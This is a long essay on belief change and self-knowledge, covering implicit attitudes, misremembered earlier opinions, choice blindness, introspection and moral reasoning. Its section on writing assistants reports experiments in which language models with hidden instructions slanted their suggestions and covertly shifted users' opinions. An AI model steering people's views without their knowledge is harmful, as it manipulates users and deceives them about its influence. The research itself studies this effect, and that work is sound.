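These data count against the idea that implicit attitudes are fixed. They can't show how any particular person's attitude changed, because different people took the test each year. An average score that falls from 0.40 to 0.36 could mean that everyone's score fell by 0.04, or that one visitor in ten now scores 0 and the rest score the same as before. The visitors also chose to take the test, and the kind of person who does so may have changed. Even if individual attitudes did shift, the averages don't show whether the cause was hearing arguments, meeting more gay colleagues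 or watching different television. Only the first would show that the attitudes respond to stated reasons.

### Two speeds of change

Smith and colleagues suggest why a person's stated beliefs and automatic reactions might differ. They hypothesize that a belief someone can report corresponds to the current firing of certain groups of neurons, which can change after a single observation or remark. What they call an implicit belief corresponds, in their account, to the strength of connections between neurons, which changes slowly over many experiences. Their own evidence is a computer simulation of a person with a fear of spiders.

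The simulated patient has an explicit belief about whether the spider is dangerous, and implicit expectations about what will happen if she approaches it. The expectations depend on the explicit belief, and the researchers could vary how strongly. When a patient convinced of the danger was free to choose, she kept avoiding the spider and so never learned that it was harmless. The researchers then simulated exposure therapy by making her approach it up to 200 times.

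If the patient started out 90% sure that the spider was dangerous, she needed about 100 of these trials before she would reliably approach it by herself, whether the link was weak or strong, but what she learned depended on the link. With a strong link, she came to believe that the spider was safe, but her expectations about dangerous spiders did not change. If the thought of danger returned, so would her avoidance. With a weak link, she still believed that the spider was dangerous but no longer expected anything bad to happen when she approached it. A patient who began with no firm opinion and a weak link needed fewer than 50 trials and came to expect a good outcome whichever belief she held. Smith and colleagues therefore predict that therapists may get more lasting results by making patients unsure about the danger than by convincing them that they are safe.

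The "fast" belief doesn't always change first, and in the weak-link patient it hardly changed at all. The simulation also can't show that implicit beliefs are unconscious, because the researchers built the model so that the patient couldn't report them. They chose its settings to produce plausible behaviour, and say it still needs testing in experiments with real people.

A simpler calculation shows how large the gap between the two speeds can be. A walker believes that a wire fence is electrified. He brushes against it, feels nothing, sees that the cable is unplugged and concludes that the fence is off. His stated belief has changed after one touch. Let V be the strength of his automatic expectation of a shock, which starts at 1, and suppose that each harmless touch moves it a tenth of the way towards 0:

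V ← V + 0.1(0 − V)

Each touch leaves V at 90% of its previous value. V is 0.9 after the first touch, then 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.53. It drops below 0.5 only on the seventh touch, to 0.48. If he flinches whenever V is above 0.5, he will flinch six more times at a fence he knows is off.

The rule has the same form as the running estimate for the late buses, except that the step stays at a tenth instead of shrinking. The number seven depends entirely on the step size. With a step of a half, V would be 0.25 after two touches, and the walker would stop flinching almost as soon as his belief changed. The rule also assumes that only touching the fence affects V, so it would be the wrong model for him if he stopped flinching as soon as he saw the unplugged cable.

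If the model is right, what he knows about the cable will never change V. Suppose he finds the fence unpleasant and keeps away from it after the first touch. V stays at 0.9, and he may tell people for years that the fence is off and still flinch the next time he has to climb over it.

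## Not noticing that a view has changed, or what changed it

The walker knows that he has changed his mind about the fence, and why. The commuter may not have noticed her opinion of the 8:10 bus changing, may misremember what she thought in spring, or may be wrong about what changed her opinion. These failures can occur separately. For example, someone who notices in June that she no longer likes the bus may still be convinced a year later that she never liked it.

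None of them shows that Emily changed her mind without conscious reasoning, since she may have reasoned and then forgotten. Most of the experiments test what people can report afterwards, so they are weaker evidence than they seem of what people were thinking at the time.

### Remembering the old view as closer to the new one

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) reports the most direct test. At the start of a semester, psychology students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). Wolfe and Williams invited only students with firm opinions (ratings of 1 to 3 or 7 to 9). About two months later, each student read a one-sided text of about 1,900 words about the research. One version argued that spanking makes children more compliant and that Sweden's ban on it had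 done harm. The other stressed long-term damage to children and disputed the claims about Sweden.

Afterwards the students rated their belief again. The experimenter took that sheet away and asked them to circle, on a new one, the number they had given at the beginning of the semester. In the first experiment, 128 students read on a screen, one sentence at a time. In the second, 117 students read on paper and could take notes.

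Wolfe and Williams reversed the believers' ratings so that they could combine the two groups. In the table, 1 means the most extreme form of a student's initial view and 5 means unsure.

| | Belief before | Belief after | Recalled earlier belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First experiment, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second experiment, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
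| Second experiment, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read a text opposing their opinion became much less sure of it, and they remembered having been less sure before reading it than they had been. In both experiments, their recollections were closer to their new belief than to their old one.

Some of this movement had nothing to do with the text. When researchers select people for extreme ratings, some of those people will have given more extreme ratings than usual that day, and their later ratings will drift back towards the middle. That probably explains why even students who read a text they agreed with ended up slightly more moderate. Subtracting those students' drift leaves a change in belief of 1.37 points in the first experiment and 1.42 in the second. The same subtraction leaves changes of 0.93 and 0.88 in the students' recollections, roughly two-thirds as large.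 In both experiments, whether the text agreed with the students accounted for about 15% of the variation in how far their beliefs moved.

Wolfe and Williams also found that the students whose beliefs had changed most made the largest errors in remembering their earlier beliefs. Once they allowed for the amount of belief change, which text a student had read made no further difference to these errors. They conclude that people don't monitor changes in their beliefs as they happen, and later reconstruct the old belief from whatever is most salient, usually the new belief. But the correlation is partly built into the scoring, because both measures are differences from the same first rating. If a student meant to circle 3 in September but circled 1 by mistake, and later still believed 3 and remembered believing 3, she would seem to have changed her belief by two points and misremembered it by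 two points.

The recollections have other possible explanations. The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people start from what they think now and ask themselves whether it is the kind of thing that changes. If they assume it isn't, they infer that they always thought what they think today. Some students may also have had no real opinion in September and made one up for the questionnaire, which would leave them little to remember.

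Students who understood the text better, judged by how many of its sentences they recognised or how much of its evidence they could list, were no better at remembering their earlier belief. This fits the suggestion that keeping track of an argument and keeping track of one's own opinion are different tasks.

The students had plenty of opportunity to reason explicitly, since they read several pages of evidence and, in the second experiment, studied it as they would for an exam. Many of them probably thought consciously about whether the evidence was any good. The result therefore suggests that people can be unaware that their view has changed even when they changed it by reasoning. It is poor evidence that the students changed their minds without reasoning.

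The method goes back to a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, which Wolfe and Williams describe. High-school students gave their views on bussing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration, then discussed the issue in small groups with others who agreed with them. In each group, someone working for the experimenters argued strongly for the opposite side. The students moved towards that side, and afterwards remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than they had been. These students had also spent the session hearing and giving arguments.

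Wolfe's student Denison later repeated the experiment with texts about gun control. *Awareness of Belief Change About Gun Control Predicts Information Seeking* (Denison, 2019) reports the same bias in memory. When Denison offered participants more articles to read, those who had remembered their earlier belief more accurately were more likely to read further about gun control, though not about unrelated topics. Perhaps people who notice that evidence can change their beliefs become more willing to read it. Or perhaps people interested in gun control remember their opinions about it better and also like reading about it.

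### Defending an answer one never gave

In those experiments, a new belief distorted people's memory of the old one. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden have reversed the order by giving people a false record of their answers and observing what happens to their opinions. When people don't notice that the record differs from what they said, the researchers call it choice blindness.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked people to fill in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. The researchers then used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of two of each person's answers, and invited participants to explain their views. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two changes. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

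In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tried the same thing during a Swedish general election, with issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. They altered people's answers to place them in the opposing camp, discussed the answers with them, added up their scores and asked again how they meant to vote. People noticed no more than 22% of the changes.

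A participant may accept an altered answer without changing her mind, because she trusts the form more than her own memory or feels awkward about telling a researcher that it is wrong. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested for a lasting effect by asking people to rate the same political issues again later in the session and a week afterwards. Their ratings shifted towards the false answers, and the shift lasted the week. It was larger among people who had argued for the false answer than among those who had only confirmed it.

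A woman who explains why she favours a higher petrol tax, when she had in fact opposed it, is reasoning consciously. She is unaware only that the opinion wasn't hers, and her reasoning seems to help change her mind. The people who just confirmed an answer also shifted, but they may have thought of arguments without saying them.

The false record can alter memory as well. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people answered questions about something they had witnessed, and the researchers changed some of the answers. When people didn't notice the change, their later answer differed from their original one 70% of the time, nearly always in the direction of the change. For unaltered answers, the figure was 19%. Part of this gap may come from selection, since people are presumably least likely to notice changes to answers about things they remember poorly, and they are also most likely to answer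 those questions differently the second time.

It is less certain how far such effects extend to politics. According to *Depolarizing American voters*, false feedback about their survey responses led both Democrats and Republicans to see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily. But in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in how Argentinians intended to vote, unlike in Sweden. They also report that people were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, which they call "unconscious detection of self-deception". A simpler explanation is that people were less sure of those answers to begin with, and so didn't notice the alteration.

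### Preferences that follow a forgotten choice

All of these people could at least remember taking part. In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues studied patients with amnesia, who forget recent events almost at once. The patients ranked a set of art prints, chose between some of them and then ranked them again. After such a choice, people usually rank what they chose higher than before and what they gave up lower. The standard explanation is that turning down something good is uncomfortable, so people persuade themselves that it wasn't so good after all. Marcus's affection for the fraternity that hazed him is a more painful case of the same thing.

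The patients' rankings of the prints moved about as much as other people's did, even though the patients could not recall which prints they had chosen. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can bring their attitudes into line with their behaviour without consciously remembering the behaviour.

Even taken at face value, this shows that memory is not needed but does not show what happened during the choice. A patient might have looked at the rejected print, thought its colours were rather muddy, and forgotten the thought a few minutes later.

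M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen raised a more damaging objection in 2010. They proved that the procedure can produce the same shift even when people's preferences never change, if rankings measure preference imperfectly and choices depend partly on preference.

An example with ratings out of 10 and invented numbers shows how. A woman's liking for a picture of a harbour averages 6, and her liking for a picture of a garden averages 4. Her ratings wobble, and on the first occasion she happens to give both a 5. The researcher picks this pair because it looks like a difficult choice. When she chooses, she follows her settled taste 80% of the time and takes the harbour. Her second ratings average 6 and 4, as they always have. The picture she chose is therefore ahead by 2 points in 80% of cases and behind by 2 points in the other 20%, so on average it leads by

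0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

points. It started level. The researcher will conclude that choosing the picture made her like it more, but the choice only revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed.

Amnesia would make no difference to this, because a patient can have steady tastes without remembering what she chose. So Chen and Risen's argument also predicts the seemingly surprising finding that patients and other people shift equally. They tested the argument by having some people rank everything twice before choosing. The items people later chose had already risen between the two rankings, so the choice couldn't have caused the rise. To show that forgotten choices change preferences, an experiment would need to find a larger shift when amnesic patients choose after the first ranking than when they choose after the second.

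### Naming the wrong cause

The best-known claim about the third failure comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people explain their own judgments by asking, in effect, what would plausibly have led to them, rather than by looking inward and observing the cause. A person would then know no more about the workings of her own mind than an outsider who knew her history well and had seen what she saw.

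In their most famous study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played any part.

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, objects that Nisbett and Wilson conflate what caused a person's choice with her own reason for it, the consideration she acted on. A shopper who takes the fourth pair because it seems sheerer is wrong about the stockings, but she may be right about her reason. The position of the stockings could explain why they seemed sheerer without being one of her reasons. Sandis compares this with a cow that dies of BSE, where the disease explains the death but isn't the cow's reason for dying.

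Sandis also cites a market-research study in which housewives tried what they thought were three different detergents, though only the boxes differed. The women reported that the powder from the yellow box was too strong and sometimes ruined their clothes, and many said that the powder from the blue box left clothes looking dirty. As Sandis sees it, a woman who then bought the third brand did so because she thought it cleaned better, and the box explains how she came to think so.

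This correction is fair, and it resembles Newell and Shanks's warning about the diner who orders spinach. Wilson and Nisbett themselves suggested in 1978 that people might prefer whichever item they examine last. Someone who worked along the row and thought each pair at least as good as the one before would choose the rightmost pair, and she would be correct to say that she never considered position.

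However, the distinction helps with only part of the problem. A shopper who thought "these are sheerer" and then chose has reported her reason accurately, but one who chose first and thought of sheerness when the researcher asked has made her reason up. The stocking study's results fit both cases. Sandis holds that no evidence shows people are systematically deceived about the considerations they act on at the time. The Swedish surveys give some reason to doubt this, since a person who sincerely explains an answer she never gave can't be reporting what led to it. Sandis might answer that she is giving her reasons for the view she now thinks she holds, and that may be all she means to do.

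Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends heavily on what researchers ask and how people produce the answer. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with an outsider also proves less than it seems to. If the commuter and her colleague both say that late buses put her off the 8:10, she may be guessing, as he is, or she may have noticed her real reason, which happens to be the obvious one.

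Officials who decide asylum claims often treat it as a sign of lying when a claimant can't explain his own thinking, such as why he left something out of an earlier statement. To find out whether this is reasonable, Hynie, O'Hagan and colleagues (2026), in *"I must have been confused." Thinking about thinking in refugee status decision-making*, reviewed 62 papers reporting 108 studies of how well people understand their own mental processes.

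They conclude that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions and judgments. But this understanding is often partial or mistaken because people misunderstand how memory and thinking work, and some of it may be unconscious. This claim is milder than Nisbett and Wilson's, but it is enough to undermine the officials' assumption. The review surveys findings without weighing the quality of each study. Many of the studies concern how accurately people judge their own memory or performance, and someone could be good at that while having little idea why she changed her mind about the death penalty.

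### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Recent experiments with AI writing tools show several of these failures together. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words by pressing a key. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side.

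In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved them by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small, but they came from a few minutes of writing.

Few participants noticed the slant. Among those whose opinion the assistant supported, 10% said that its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, and about 34% thought that it had inspired or changed their argument. Among those whose opinion it opposed, the figures were 30% and about 20%.

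The gap between 35% and 45% doesn't show that most people changed their minds without knowing it. It could arise if the assistant changed the answer of one person in ten and had no effect on the other nine, who would then be right to deny any influence. To show that people are unaware of being influenced, researchers would have to find that the particular people whose answers changed because of the assistant are among those who deny it.

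Jakesch and colleagues also asked people at the end what they had thought before they started. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, but the opinions they recalled differed by 0.14 standard deviations. Presumably people's new opinions had affected their memories, as happened with the students who read about spanking.

The researchers think that the influence was at least partly subconscious, because the writers leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas someone persuaded by arguments should move gradually, and because so few noticed the slant. But a writer can think carefully about each suggestion and find it convincing without asking whether all the suggestions favour the same side. She would then know the reasons well without noticing the bias.

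A larger project led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, with some of the same researchers, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the assistant's words. The effect was weaker in another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, so new information is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

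The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. People who wrote with the slanted assistant again moved towards the view its suggestions favoured, while people who wrote alone did not. Most people who saw slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. According to Scientific American, they also tended not to notice that their own thinking had changed.

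Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. People may have consciously adjusted their stated opinion to fit what they had written. They may have inferred their opinion from their own essay, much as people seem to do with an altered survey. Or the assistant's side of the argument may have come to mind more easily. People who consciously adjusted their opinion might still deny being influenced, because they preferred not to mention it or soon forgot, so a denial doesn't show which explanation is right. Asking some writers to think aloud as each suggestion appears would be more informative, though it might make them more critical of the suggestions.

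In the second experiment, the researchers warned some writers beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately after they wrote. To the researchers' surprise, neither approach made a detectable difference to how far the writers' opinions moved, though the experiment divided its participants among several conditions and could have missed a small benefit. A warning might fail because a writer who knows the assistant is biased still doesn't know which points in her essay she would have thought of without it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether the warning would work better beside each suggestion, while the writer can still tell the assistant's idea from her own.

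## What conscious reasoning contributes to a change of belief

Williams-Ceci's team warned people about the slanted assistant, which gave them good reason to examine their opinions, but the warning made no detectable difference. Perhaps they never did so, or perhaps conscious reasoning does less to change beliefs than people suppose. If the commuter goes through the late buses she remembers and says to herself, "I was wrong about the 8:10," her reasoning may have changed her belief, or she may have changed her mind weeks earlier and only now put it into words.

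### The sentence in her head

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that such a sentence is never the change of mind itself. His argument, which he summarises in *Who's in charge anyway?*, a post for Oxford University Press, runs as follows:

1. A mental state is conscious only if the mind broadcasts it through working memory, the short-term store that holds a phone number until someone can write it down. Broadcasting makes the state available at once to the systems that draw inferences, form memories and produce speech.
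2. The mind broadcasts only contents with a sensory basis, such as sights, remembered scenes and inner speech.
3. Judgments are not sensory. To judge that a bus is unreliable is not to see or hear anything, even in imagination.
4. So no judgment is conscious.

On this view, the commuter hears "I was wrong" in her head and interprets it as expressing a judgment, so quickly that she doesn't notice doing so. She would interpret the same words from a colleague in much the same way. In an interview with Steve Ayan, *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, Carruthers adds that a rival theory of consciousness leads to the same result. According to that theory, a state is conscious if the person knows of it without interpreting herself, and he thinks nobody knows their own judgments that way.

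The second premise is the one most open to doubt. Carruthers grants that people seem to hear the meaning of speech along with its sound, so a critic could say that an abstract thought reaches working memory whenever a meaningful sentence does. Carruthers could reply that the same sentence might run through the commuter's head while she rehearses an apology, so she can hear the sentence and its meaning without judging that it is true.

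A reader of the post asked why indirect awareness of a decision isn't another way of being conscious of it. Carruthers answered that a conscious state must be immediately available, whereas a decision affects speech and memory only through the inner sentence that expresses it. But if "conscious" means available for report, reasoning and controlling action, the commuter's new belief seems to be conscious, since she can tell her colleague about it and plan around it. The disagreement is then largely about whether availability has to be immediate.

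Carruthers says in the interview that conscious reflection affects behaviour, and in the post that broadcasting coordinates the mind's various systems. So even if "I was wrong" is not a judgment, hearing it might help produce one.

### What a person can and can't do by thinking

Most of the detailed criticism concerns decisions. In *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, Shepherd examines two experiments that Carruthers cites as evidence that people wrongly believe they have consciously decided something. In one, people heard a click and chose which index finger to move, while a magnetic pulse stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement. Of those who moved within a fifth of a second, 80% moved the finger on the opposite side from the pulse. Slower people showed no such bias. Shepherd suggests that the pulse merely swayed a choice between nearly balanced options.

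In the other experiment, a participant and an actor moved a cursor together. When the actor secretly forced it to stop at an object whose name the participant had heard five seconds earlier, participants rated the stop as about 60% intended. But they rated unforced stops at only 56%, so Shepherd doubts that the ratings show people claiming to have made a decision.

Carruthers also argues that a real decision must lead to action without further practical reasoning. He thinks that someone who says to herself "I'm leaving" must still unconsciously conclude that she has decided to leave, and want to do what she has decided. Shepherd sees no need for these extra steps, because an intention is already a commitment to act. He adds that even if they exist, the conscious step may still control the process. If telling herself to get off the couch makes someone 90% likely to form the intention to do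 it, he thinks it would be reasonable to call the whole process a conscious decision.

Shepherd accepts that Carruthers may be right about judgments, and his reply to Carruthers is harder to extend to judgments. A person who tells herself to flex her left hand usually will, but she can't make herself believe that the 8:10 is punctual by telling herself it is.

A person can choose to gather evidence, for example by checking a timetable. Ziff (2024), in *How to make up your mind*, describes conscious reasoning as a voluntary activity whose conclusion is involuntary. A reasoner chooses to search her memory, re-examine evidence such as a bloody knife, or say a possible conclusion aloud. But she can't choose whether she finds herself endorsing the conclusion when she says it.

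In Ziff's example, a detective reasons that if there is a picture of Gus in a certain shirt, Gus must be the murderer. She finds the picture and draws the conclusion, but as she says it she thinks, "Or does he? That still does not seem right." She accepts both premises and sees that the conclusion follows, but she still isn't convinced. Ziff thinks she should treat the doubt as a sign of evidence she hasn't yet put into words, and keep investigating.

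This account holds even if Carruthers is right about the last step. Ziff thinks careful reasoning needs felt experience of the evidence, which is more than access, but the main point is that a person can control what she considers and for how long without controlling the verdict. This leaves open how often the verdict depends on what she considered.

### Verdicts that come before the reasons

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that conscious reasoning seldom changes a person's mind, at least in moral matters. He proposed that people reach a verdict by quick intuition and then reason mainly to justify it, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers found reasons for preferring a pair of stockings. He thought private reasoning could overturn an intuition, but only rarely. He gave a larger role to other people, whose arguments can prompt a new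 intuition.

Haidt's best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding. He and his colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned the risk of a disabled child, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and when they mentioned emotional harm, he reminded them that there was none. Many gave up one reason after another but still said it was wrong, and some said they couldn't explain it but just knew.

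Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman objected in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) that the students may not have believed the story. Someone who doubts that siblings could do this without damaging their relationship has a reason for her verdict, even if the interviewer says there was no damage. When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or on a moral rule, they found little evidence of dumbfounding. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that ticking a reason on a list does not show that a verdict rests on it. They checked whether people also mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it consistently to other cases. Few people did both, and dumbfounding reappeared under this stricter test.

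So dumbfounding probably occurs, but it supports only part of Haidt's claim. Someone who keeps her verdict after all her arguments for it fail wasn't relying on those arguments alone. She might have a reason she has forgotten, or one she can't put into words, like the listener who judged the post office clerk to be kind. A short interview about incest is also weak evidence of what happens when someone spends a month wondering whether to eat meat.

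### Lazy with one's own arguments, strict with other people's

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offered an explanation for why people reason this way in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They argue that reasoning evolved for argument between people, to persuade others and to judge whether to be persuaded. A speaker who wants to convince someone needs points in favour of her own view, so a bias towards such points is useful to her. The listener should be more demanding because he doesn't want to be misled.

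If they are right, people should judge an argument more strictly when they think it is someone else's. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche et al., 2016) tested this. People solved logic problems and gave reasons for their answers. The researchers later showed them one of their own answers, with the reasons they had given, as if it were another participant's. Among those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was bad. People who miss the trick may be those who cared least about their answers, so the proportion who reject their own argument might be lower when the argument matters to them. Still, the result suggests that many people can find the flaw in a bad argument but don't look for it when the argument is theirs.

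Solitary reflection may therefore strengthen the case for a belief without changing it. Byrd, in *Is Reflective Reasoning Supposed To Change Your Mind?*, contrasts a pastor of thirty years with someone on his third visit to the church. The visitor would lose little if he stopped believing in God, while the pastor would lose his job and most of his friends. Byrd suggests that reflection is more likely to give the pastor new reasons for his belief than to change it. Mercier and Sperber's theory implies that he would reason better with an atheist than alone.

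### Arguing about conspiracies with a chatbot

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether arguments change beliefs, because many psychologists have thought that people hold them to meet emotional or social needs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a conspiracy theory they accepted and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence point by point. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and the rest as misleading.

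These figures warrant some caution because *Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that problems with the public dataset made some of the published values hard to reproduce, and that the researchers had found inconsistencies in how they applied their screening criteria.

The same team has since run two experiments with 2,193 people in total. In the first, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average starting rating was about 82.

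| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. In the second experiment, the standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message by 11.8, while a chat about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, lowered it by 1.4. The effect therefore doesn't require a friendly exchange or a machine that seems neutral. In the 2026 figures, belief still fell a little when the AI gave no counterevidence, so *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) goes too far in describing the effect as having disappeared.

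The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing facts, because an AI that couldn't use them told more stories and talked more about the harm that conspiracy beliefs do. The first experiment could reliably detect only large differences between versions, of about 6 or 7 points. Most people remained believers. Even in the second experiment, only 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after the standard conversation.

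Still, this is good evidence that stated reasons change beliefs, including firmly held ones. It is less clear that consciously weighing the reasons causes the change. A man who reads that jet fuel can weaken steel without melting it may ask himself whether this answers his point about the towers, or he may simply find himself less sure. He is aware of the evidence in both cases but deliberates about it only in the first.

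In data from the 2024 study, the conversation had a larger effect on people who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking, as one would expect if they were weighing the evidence. But they completed the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, and even people with fairly low scores moved by about 12 points. The effect was also larger among people who trusted AI more, so deference probably played some part, though the conversation also worked on people with little trust in AI.

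The change lasted two months, which is consistent with people having changed their minds for reasons. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* treats persistence as one sign that someone changed a judgment for a reason. But persistence isn't decisive, because opinions that shifted after a falsified survey in Sweden stayed shifted for a week. A more direct test would give all participants the same facts but make half of them remember a string of digits while they read, to interfere with their thinking. If their beliefs fell as far as everyone else's, deliberation would be less important than the evidence itself.

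### Asking people to reflect

*Thinking about Believing* (O'Leary and Fletcher, 2024) came closer to testing the thinking separately. The researchers asked 155 students to answer, on a scale from 1 to 6, whether scientists should be able to modify human DNA, then gave each a short passage arguing for the other side. Half the students answered questions about how the passage compared with their own beliefs and which parts convinced them. The other half answered questions about the passage's grammar and how well an English learner would understand it.

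Both groups moved towards the passage's position, by 0.82 points after reflecting on their beliefs and by 0.47 after considering the grammar. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of reflection, calculated from the averages and spread of the scores, is about −0.02 to 0.72 points, so the reflection questions may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the change.

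The grammar questions were also a poor way to prevent reflection, because a student can't easily judge how well an argument is written without noticing whether it is any good. O'Leary and Fletcher had no group that read the passage without questions, and they didn't test whether the changes lasted. Some of the movement in both groups may have been noise, since the researchers gave everyone an argument against the side they had just chosen. An undecided student who happened to pick "slightly agree" could pick "slightly disagree" a few minutes later without having changed her mind. The experiment is therefore compatible with reflection mattering a lot, and also with people taking in an argument while attending to its grammar.

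### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

Reasoning can also fail to change a belief when it should. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief survives the loss of its evidence. In the suicide-note study, which Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard published in 1975, people continued to trust their scores after learning that the scores were invented.

One explanation is that people find other reasons for a belief while they still trust the original evidence. A woman who is told she scored well at spotting real notes may recall that friends confide in her. When she learns that the score was fake, she still remembers that they do.

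Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested this idea in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980). They gave students two case studies suggesting that people who take risks make either better or worse firefighters. Some students wrote an explanation of the link. The students kept believing in the link after learning that the case studies were fictitious, and the results suggested that thinking up explanations was partly responsible. Either link is easy to explain, since a bold firefighter may save more people and a cautious one may make fewer mistakes.

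In this experiment, conscious reasoning seems to have helped to preserve a belief. This is partly reasonable, because a student who has thought of a plausible reason why boldness helps still has that reason after the case studies are discredited. Her mistake is to forget that she would have found an equally good reason for the opposite conclusion if the researchers had given her the other pair of cases.

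A person can also accept an argument but fail to live by it. Ziff borrows Schwitzgebel's case of Daniel, a doctoral student who has concluded that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as anyone else. He has good reasons for this and votes accordingly, but he talks down to waiters. Unlike the detective, Daniel endorses his conclusion. Ziff says Daniel has a "committed belief", one that he treats as true in conscious reasoning and can defend when asked, whatever his other reactions are.

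### If it can't change, is it a belief?

Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that anyone who has a belief is able to revise it in response to strong enough evidence against it. Her reasons are that people rationally ought to revise a belief when they have such evidence, and that nobody can be obliged to do something they can't do. If someone is unable to revise a state in this way, then on her view it is not a belief but something else, such as a pretence or an assumption. This gives a way to tell a belief that someone fails to update from a state that was never a belief.

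The ability in question depends on a person's current psychological mechanisms and skills. She need not exercise it voluntarily, just as people can recognise a friend's voice without choosing to. She may also have the ability even if another mental state stops her from using it. Suppose a woman's affection for a friend stops her from accepting that the friend has stolen from her. If she would accept it once her affection faded, she has the ability, and her view of her friend is a belief.

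Helton contrasts this with the case of Sheryl, who learned from good evidence that the farmers' market is on Fridays and then suffered a small brain injury that left her unable to revise this one view. Flyers and friends tell her that the market has moved to Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday. Helton concludes that Sheryl no longer believes the market is on Fridays, even though she sincerely says it is, acts on that view and reasons from it.

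It is hard to accept that Sheryl's view is no longer a belief after her injury. Before the injury, she acted on the same view by going to the same place for the same reason, and it was a belief then. One could instead say that she still has the belief but that the injury excuses her from the obligation to revise it, or that she falls short of a standard she can't meet. Helton acknowledges that the conclusion is counterintuitive, and argues that other states, such as elaborate fantasies, can also guide action and speech without being beliefs.

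Her test is still useful for less extreme cases. Ross and his colleagues found that the false scores had much less influence when they told people about belief perseverance and how it might affect them. So the participants were able to change their opinion of themselves, but had failed to do so. Helton's thesis is about evidence that a belief is false, whereas these people had only lost their evidence that it was true. The same reasoning seems to apply, though, so persevering beliefs look like real beliefs that people have updated badly.

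The test does not quickly settle Daniel's case. His condescension might disappear after a month of waiting tables, which would show that he can change but not that he is responding to evidence about what waiters deserve. If it disappeared as soon as he noticed how skilled the work was, it would be more plausible that he had until then believed the work was beneath him.

### What reasoning adds

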